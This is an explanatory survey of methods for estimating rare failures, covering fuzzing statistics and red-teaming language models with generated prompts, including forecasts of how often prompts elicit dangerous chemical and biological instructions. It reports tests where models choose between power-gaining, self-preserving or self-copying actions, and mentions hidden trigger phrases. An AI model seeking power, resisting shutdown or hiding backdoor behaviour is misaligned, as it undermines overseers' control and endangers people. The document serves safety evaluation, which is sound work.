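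### Artificial prompts for full-size models

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, tested splitting on much larger models, including two they could reach only through a paid service. Their method, RareTrap, needs only the model's replies. It looks for replies that waste computing power, either by running to at least 20,000 tokens or by repeating themselves almost completely. Length is a convenient score because a reply can approach the 20,000-token threshold gradually.

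RareTrap builds each prompt from 200 random numbers. It converts them into 40 points in the space that a second, usually small, language model uses to represent tokens, then takes the token nearest to each point. A small change in the numbers therefore changes only some of the tokens, which provides the small steps that splitting requires. However, the method doesn't ensure that the 40 tokens form a sentence.

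For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at a high reasoning setting, the longest tenth of the first 1,000 replies had at least 878 tokens. The next two thresholds were 1,719 and 8,118 tokens, and 33.5% of the final set reached 20,000. Multiplying the fractions (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335) gives an estimate of about one prompt in 3,000. This took 3,700 runs, in which plain sampling would have produced only about one reply that long. For GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting, the estimate was 1.3%.

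Eshra and colleagues checked four other estimates against plain sampling, and the averages over five runs agreed. They claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities in that check, so the method's accuracy for much rarer failures is untested.

The estimates depend heavily on how RareTrap makes its prompts. When Nemotron Nano 9B, an open model from NVIDIA, supplied the space of tokens itself, 54.5% of the prompts led it to write at least 20,000 tokens. When a small Qwen model supplied the space, 0.93% did. Eshra and colleagues therefore present their results as a comparison of models on the same prompts, not an estimate of how often the behaviour occurs in real use. Even the comparison can be hard to interpret, because the provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the prompts sent to Claude, which probably lowered its estimate.

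A more useful estimate would combine real conversations with a method for rare events. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the conversations in which failures are likely, then correcting the estimate for the oversampling. This could work for failures that existing conversations can trigger, but not for those that depend on a tool or an ability that earlier models lacked.

Splitting would also need a way to alter a conversation and know how likely users are to write the new version. Wu and Hilton suggest taking the inputs from a separate generative model. A sequence model trained on users' prompts would supply these probabilities, much as a network trained on PDF objects does for a fuzzer. The resulting failure rate would apply to the sequence model's prompts, so an evaluator would still have to check how closely those match what users write.

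## When has a model been tested enough?

Testing cannot show that a program or a language model will never fail, but the rarest results so far can suggest what further testing would find. For a fuzzer, the rarest results are the branches that only one input has reached. For a language model, Jones and colleagues use the prompts most likely to cause a failure. They used at most 1,000 prompts to forecast how likely the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 prompts would be to make the model produce a chosen harmful text. Their forecasts were right to within a factor of ten 72% of the time.

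### Counting what has appeared only once

Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, compares fuzzing to a survey of insects in a rainforest. An ecologist who has caught many species only once may well find a new species in the next catch, but if every species caught so far has turned up dozens of times, few common ones can be missing. In fuzzing, each input is a catch, and its species is whatever the tester records about the run, such as its path through the program or the crash it caused.

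The *Good-Turing estimate* puts a number on this:

chance that the next test shows something new ≈ (number of things seen exactly once) ÷ (number of tests)

This is because a test picked at random, had it come last, would have shown something new only if no other test had shown the same thing. If 20 branches have each appeared in exactly one of a fuzzer's 100,000 runs, the estimate is 20 ÷ 100,000, or 0.0002, so the tester can expect a new branch about once in 5,000 runs.

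The estimate also gives an upper bound on the risk from undiscovered crashes. If no crash has appeared yet, the first one would be something new, so its chance of appearing on the next run can't exceed the chance of seeing anything new. The bound covers only inputs the fuzzer can generate and faults its oracle can detect.

Böhme ran American Fuzzy Lop for a week on libjpeg-turbo, a library that reads images. A related formula estimates how many paths the fuzzer has yet to find by squaring the number of paths seen exactly once and dividing by double the number seen exactly twice.

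| Time | Inputs | Paths found | Seen once | Seen twice | Chance that the next input finds a new path | Estimated total paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 63.6 million | 4,944 | 447 | 70 | 7 in a million | 6,371 |
| 24 hours | 124.8 million | About 5,090 | 95 | 42 | 0.8 in a million | About 5,200 |
| 7 days | 973 million | 5,392 | Not given | Not given | Not given | 5,408 |

After 24 hours, the fuzzer's latest discovery of a new path was only 31 seconds old, which might have persuaded a tester to continue. The Good-Turing estimate for finding the next path was about 1.3 million inputs, or 15 minutes. This estimate is steadier than the time since the last discovery, which could change by a factor of 10,000 within seconds in this run.

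The estimated total was less reliable. At 24 hours, the fuzzer had found an estimated 98% of the paths it could reach. By the end of the week, it had found more paths than the estimated total, so the true share at 24 hours was at most about 95%.

### When one run reaches many branches

The Good-Turing formula gives a probability only if each test produces only one observation. A run usually executes many branches, so the formula instead estimates how many new branches the next run will reach on average. After one run through 23 branches, the estimate is 23, which can't be a probability because it is greater than 1.

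*Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) therefore counts the runs that contain something seen only once. If all 20 rare branches in the earlier example came from one unusual run, the chance of finding something new is about 1 in 100,000, not 20 in 100,000.

They tested this on eight programs with coverage guidance switched off. After 24 hours on the font library FreeType, 425 blocks of code had each appeared in only one run, and all 425 came from just 59 runs. When the fuzzer made the same number of runs again, 58 of them reached new code. Small counts were less reliable. For the image library libpng, nine such runs after six hours were followed by only one that reached new code.

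The median error across the programs was a fifth of the Good-Turing estimate's. A tester who stopped when the estimated risk fell below a set level would also waste about a seventh as much time.

### How adaptive fuzzing biases the estimate

Coverage guidance breaks the assumption that every test comes from the same distribution. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) calls the resulting error *adaptive bias*. When a fuzzer keeps an input that begins with "B", it becomes much more likely to produce "BZh" than it was at the start. The Good-Turing estimate still averages over all earlier runs, when the chance was lower, so it can underestimate the remaining risk.

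Böhme and colleagues introduced estimators that account for this. Lee and Böhme describe one that makes a separate estimate for each input in the fuzzer's pool, then weights it by the chance that the fuzzer will choose that input to alter.

Estimates of the total reachable code also tend to be too low. A proposed remedy is to wait until the number of branches seen once has fallen to the number seen twice, on the theory that coverage guidance has little effect by then. *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing* (Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan to test this by comparing estimates with guidance on and off, and by using artificial programs whose reachable code is known. The paper is a registered report, written before the experiment has results, so the remedy remains unproven.

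### Each new discovery costs more

Even with an accurate estimate, the tester still has to decide whether another discovery is worth more testing. In *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing*, Liyanage, Lee and colleagues give the example of stopping when a fuzzer finds fewer than ten new branches in 15 minutes.

Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, studied almost 300 open-source programs and found that twice as many machines find the same bugs in half the time, but finding more bugs in the same time takes exponentially more machines. Suppose one machine finds ten bugs in a day and each further bug requires twice as many machines. Finding 15 bugs in a day then takes 32 machines, and finding 20 takes 1,024.

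This pattern appears when bugs differ greatly in how rare they are. If one input in 1,000 triggers the first bug, one in 10,000 the second and one in 100,000 the third, finding each bug takes about ten times as many inputs as finding the one before. Böhme and Falk simulated larger numbers of machines by shortening the recorded times of their existing runs. This assumes that the machines share every discovery instantly, so the number of machines needed in practice would be higher.

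A long run without a new bug is therefore weak evidence that few bugs remain, because the rest may be too rare to find with the current amount of testing. More testing can also find few bugs for the effort. *Raise or Check?* (2026) simulated several strategies for deciding how many extra fuzzing sessions to give a project. One strategy used about 172 sessions for each vulnerability it found. The strategy with the highest success rate used about 680, yet its rate was only 2.78%, compared with 2.32% for the first.

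### What would count as new in a language model?

To use a Good-Turing estimate on a language model, a tester has to decide when two results count as the same. If every different wording is treated as a new species, almost every answer will be new, and the estimate will stay close to 100% however long the test runs. Zhou and colleagues' most fine-grained coverage measure had this problem.

A short fixed list of behaviours has the opposite problem. Once each behaviour on the list has appeared several times, none has appeared exactly once, so the estimate is zero, but it does not cover behaviours missing from the list.

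Grouping failures by cause would be more useful, but nobody has a reliable way to do it. Suppose a tester collects 100,000 answers, of which 50 are failures. A coarse grouping might produce one kind of failure that appears only once, while a finer grouping might produce 30 such kinds. The estimated chance that the next answer shows a new kind of failure would then be either 1 or 30 in 100,000. A judge also adds errors, because an unusual answer wrongly flagged as a failure looks like a new kind, and a failure the judge can't recognise isn't counted.

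The way the tester chooses prompts also matters. Prompts drawn independently from a fixed set of user conversations fit the formula's assumptions, but prompts from a generator model that learns from its earlier successes do not. Results from such a generator would have the same kind of bias as those from a coverage-guided fuzzer.

### Forecasting the worst prompt

Jones and colleagues avoid having to count kinds of failure by choosing one behaviour in advance. They measure each prompt's probability of eliciting it, so even prompts that produced only safe answers provide information.

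The method assumes that the highest elicitation probabilities rise in a regular way as the number of prompts grows. It has five steps:

1. Draw a small set of prompts from the distribution expected in use, and measure the elicitation probability p of each.
2. Convert each probability to a score, ψ = −log(−log p). The score rises with p and spreads out very small probabilities.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each, find the share of prompts that score at least as high, and fit a straight line: log(share) = a × ψ + b. The slope a is negative, because fewer prompts reach higher scores.
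4. For n future prompts, set the share to 1/n, since about one prompt in n should score that high. Solving for the score gives ψₙ = −(log n + b) ÷ a.
5. Convert the score back to a probability: pₙ = e^(−e^(−ψₙ)).

(The paper prints the formula in step 4 with a minus sign before b, but the plus sign follows from its own equation for the line.)

In words, the worst prompt's score rises by the same amount each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose that in a set of 1,000 prompts, one in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least one in a million, and the worst has a probability of one in 10,000. A line through those two points gives these forecasts:

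| Number of prompts | Score of the worst prompt | Its elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.63 | 0.0001% | Measured |
| 1,000 | −2.22 | 0.01% | Measured |
| 10,000 | −1.81 | 0.2% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | −1.41 | 1.7% | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | −1.00 | 6.5% | Forecast |

The forecast is that one prompt in 100,000 will fail at least 1% of the time, though no prompt in the test came close to that rate. The forecast is sensitive to the measurements. If the worst of the 1,000 prompts had a failure probability of one in 20,000 instead, the forecast for 100,000 prompts would drop from 1.7% to 0.6%.

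The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums and minimums. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of a large sample follows one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume that their scores lead to the Gumbel type, for which the line in step 3 is approximately straight at high scores. They justify this partly by analogy with training, where a language model's error falls predictably as computing power grows. The analogy makes the assumption plausible but doesn't replace testing it.

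### How accurate were the forecasts?

The main experiment concerned instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A generator model wrote 100,000 prompts for each substance. Jones and colleagues used up to 1,000 of these prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They tested two Claude models and their base models, which had not been trained to act as assistants.

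They compared their method with a log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, so ordinary prompts strongly influence its forecasts of extreme scores.

| | Jones and colleagues' method | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, in powers of ten | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |

An error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of about 50, and 2.4 is a factor of about 250. The average error looks large given that 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. A developer could not tell in advance which forecasts those were, because the method gives no measure of uncertainty.

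The method's average error fell from about 2.0 powers of ten with 100 prompts to 1.3 with 1,000, while the baseline hardly improved. The method also made fewer forecasts that were too low, which are more dangerous than high ones because they make a model look safer than it is.

Jones and colleagues made two other kinds of forecast. One was the share of prompts whose elicitation probability would exceed a threshold that almost none had reached in the test. The average error was about 0.8 powers of ten, against 3.7 for the baseline. The other was the chance of at least one failure when every prompt gets one answer:

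1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

This chance can be high even if no prompt is especially dangerous. With 1,000 test prompts, this forecast was off by an average of 1.3 powers of ten, compared with 2.5 for the baseline.

The method also worked on questions where a model had to choose between two actions, one of which would gain it power, keep it running or copy it elsewhere. The 100,000 inputs were system prompts, the instructions that a developer gives a model before a conversation. Forecasts of the highest probability were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the baseline. When no system prompt in the test had made the model prefer the misaligned action, the average errors were 14 and 18 points, so the method had a smaller advantage in the cases where a developer most needs a forecast.

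A tester can also use the forecasts to choose between a generator model that needs little compute and one that needs more but writes better prompts. Choosing this way identified the generator that would find the worse prompt 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the generator that was more often the right choice. When the two generators' results differed by a factor of more than 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

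### What the forecasts assume

Test prompts and later prompts have to come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues ensured this by drawing both from the same generator. Real users may change what they ask, and an attacker who learns from each refusal is even less likely to send prompts like those in the test. Replaying recent conversations, as Williams and colleagues did, makes the test prompts more realistic but does not remove this problem.

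The tail also has to be regular, so that the ten worst test prompts are a guide to much worse ones. Suppose a model always gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 10,000 and never to the rest. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of including none that fail. Every measured probability would then be zero, and there would be no slope to extend. A hidden trigger phrase could cause this pattern. Plain testing couldn't rule out these failures either, because by the 3/n rule, 1,000 safe answers only show that the failure rate is probably below about 0.3%.

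Regularity is harder to check over longer forecasts. The experiments covered at most a thousandfold increase in the number of prompts. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to billions, but producing that many prompts to check the forecasts would cost too much. When they compared generators, their forecasts tended to be too high, and the error was larger for longer forecasts.

Finally, most of the forecasts are about the probability of one fixed sentence, or of a revealing keyword in it, and that probability is only a proxy for harm.

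To check a broader measure, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 or sometimes 500 answers to each of 10,000 prompts and counted those containing the keyword. The average error was only 0.17 powers of ten. Part of the improvement may come from the measurement, because with 100 answers the lowest non-zero estimate is 1%, which leaves little room for an error of several powers of ten. The keyword is still a proxy, since an answer can contain it without giving useful help.

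### Replacing the proxies

Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to estimate the probability that a model gives any answer a judge considers harmful. They used 30% of Grok-3's 7,725 rewrites of harmful requests as the test set and tried to predict the highest elicitation probability among the rest.

They did not fit a line to the tail. Instead, they found the share F of test prompts whose elicitation probability was no higher than a chosen threshold. The chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds the threshold is then

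1 − Fⁿ

If 1% of the test prompts are above the threshold, the chance that at least one of 100 new prompts is above it is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The predictions closely matched the results for the remaining prompts.

This was an easier task than the one Jones and colleagues attempted, because the new prompts outnumbered the test prompts by only 2.3 to one, and the rewrites were divided at random, so nearly every request in the second group had another version in the first. The formula also can't predict anything worse than the test has already shown, because if no test prompt exceeds the threshold, F is 1 and the predicted chance is zero for any number of new prompts.

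Angell and colleagues suggest that their estimates could improve Jones and colleagues' forecasts. The combined method would use a judge instead of the fixed sentences, and it could forecast beyond the test set. The forecasts would still depend on the judge being accurate and the tail being regular.

Testing can also continue after release. Jones and colleagues propose tracking the highest elicitation probability among users' prompts and updating the forecast as more prompts arrive. A developer could then estimate how much longer the model can run before the risk passes a chosen limit. If users' behaviour changed, the developer would have newer prompts on which to base the forecast.
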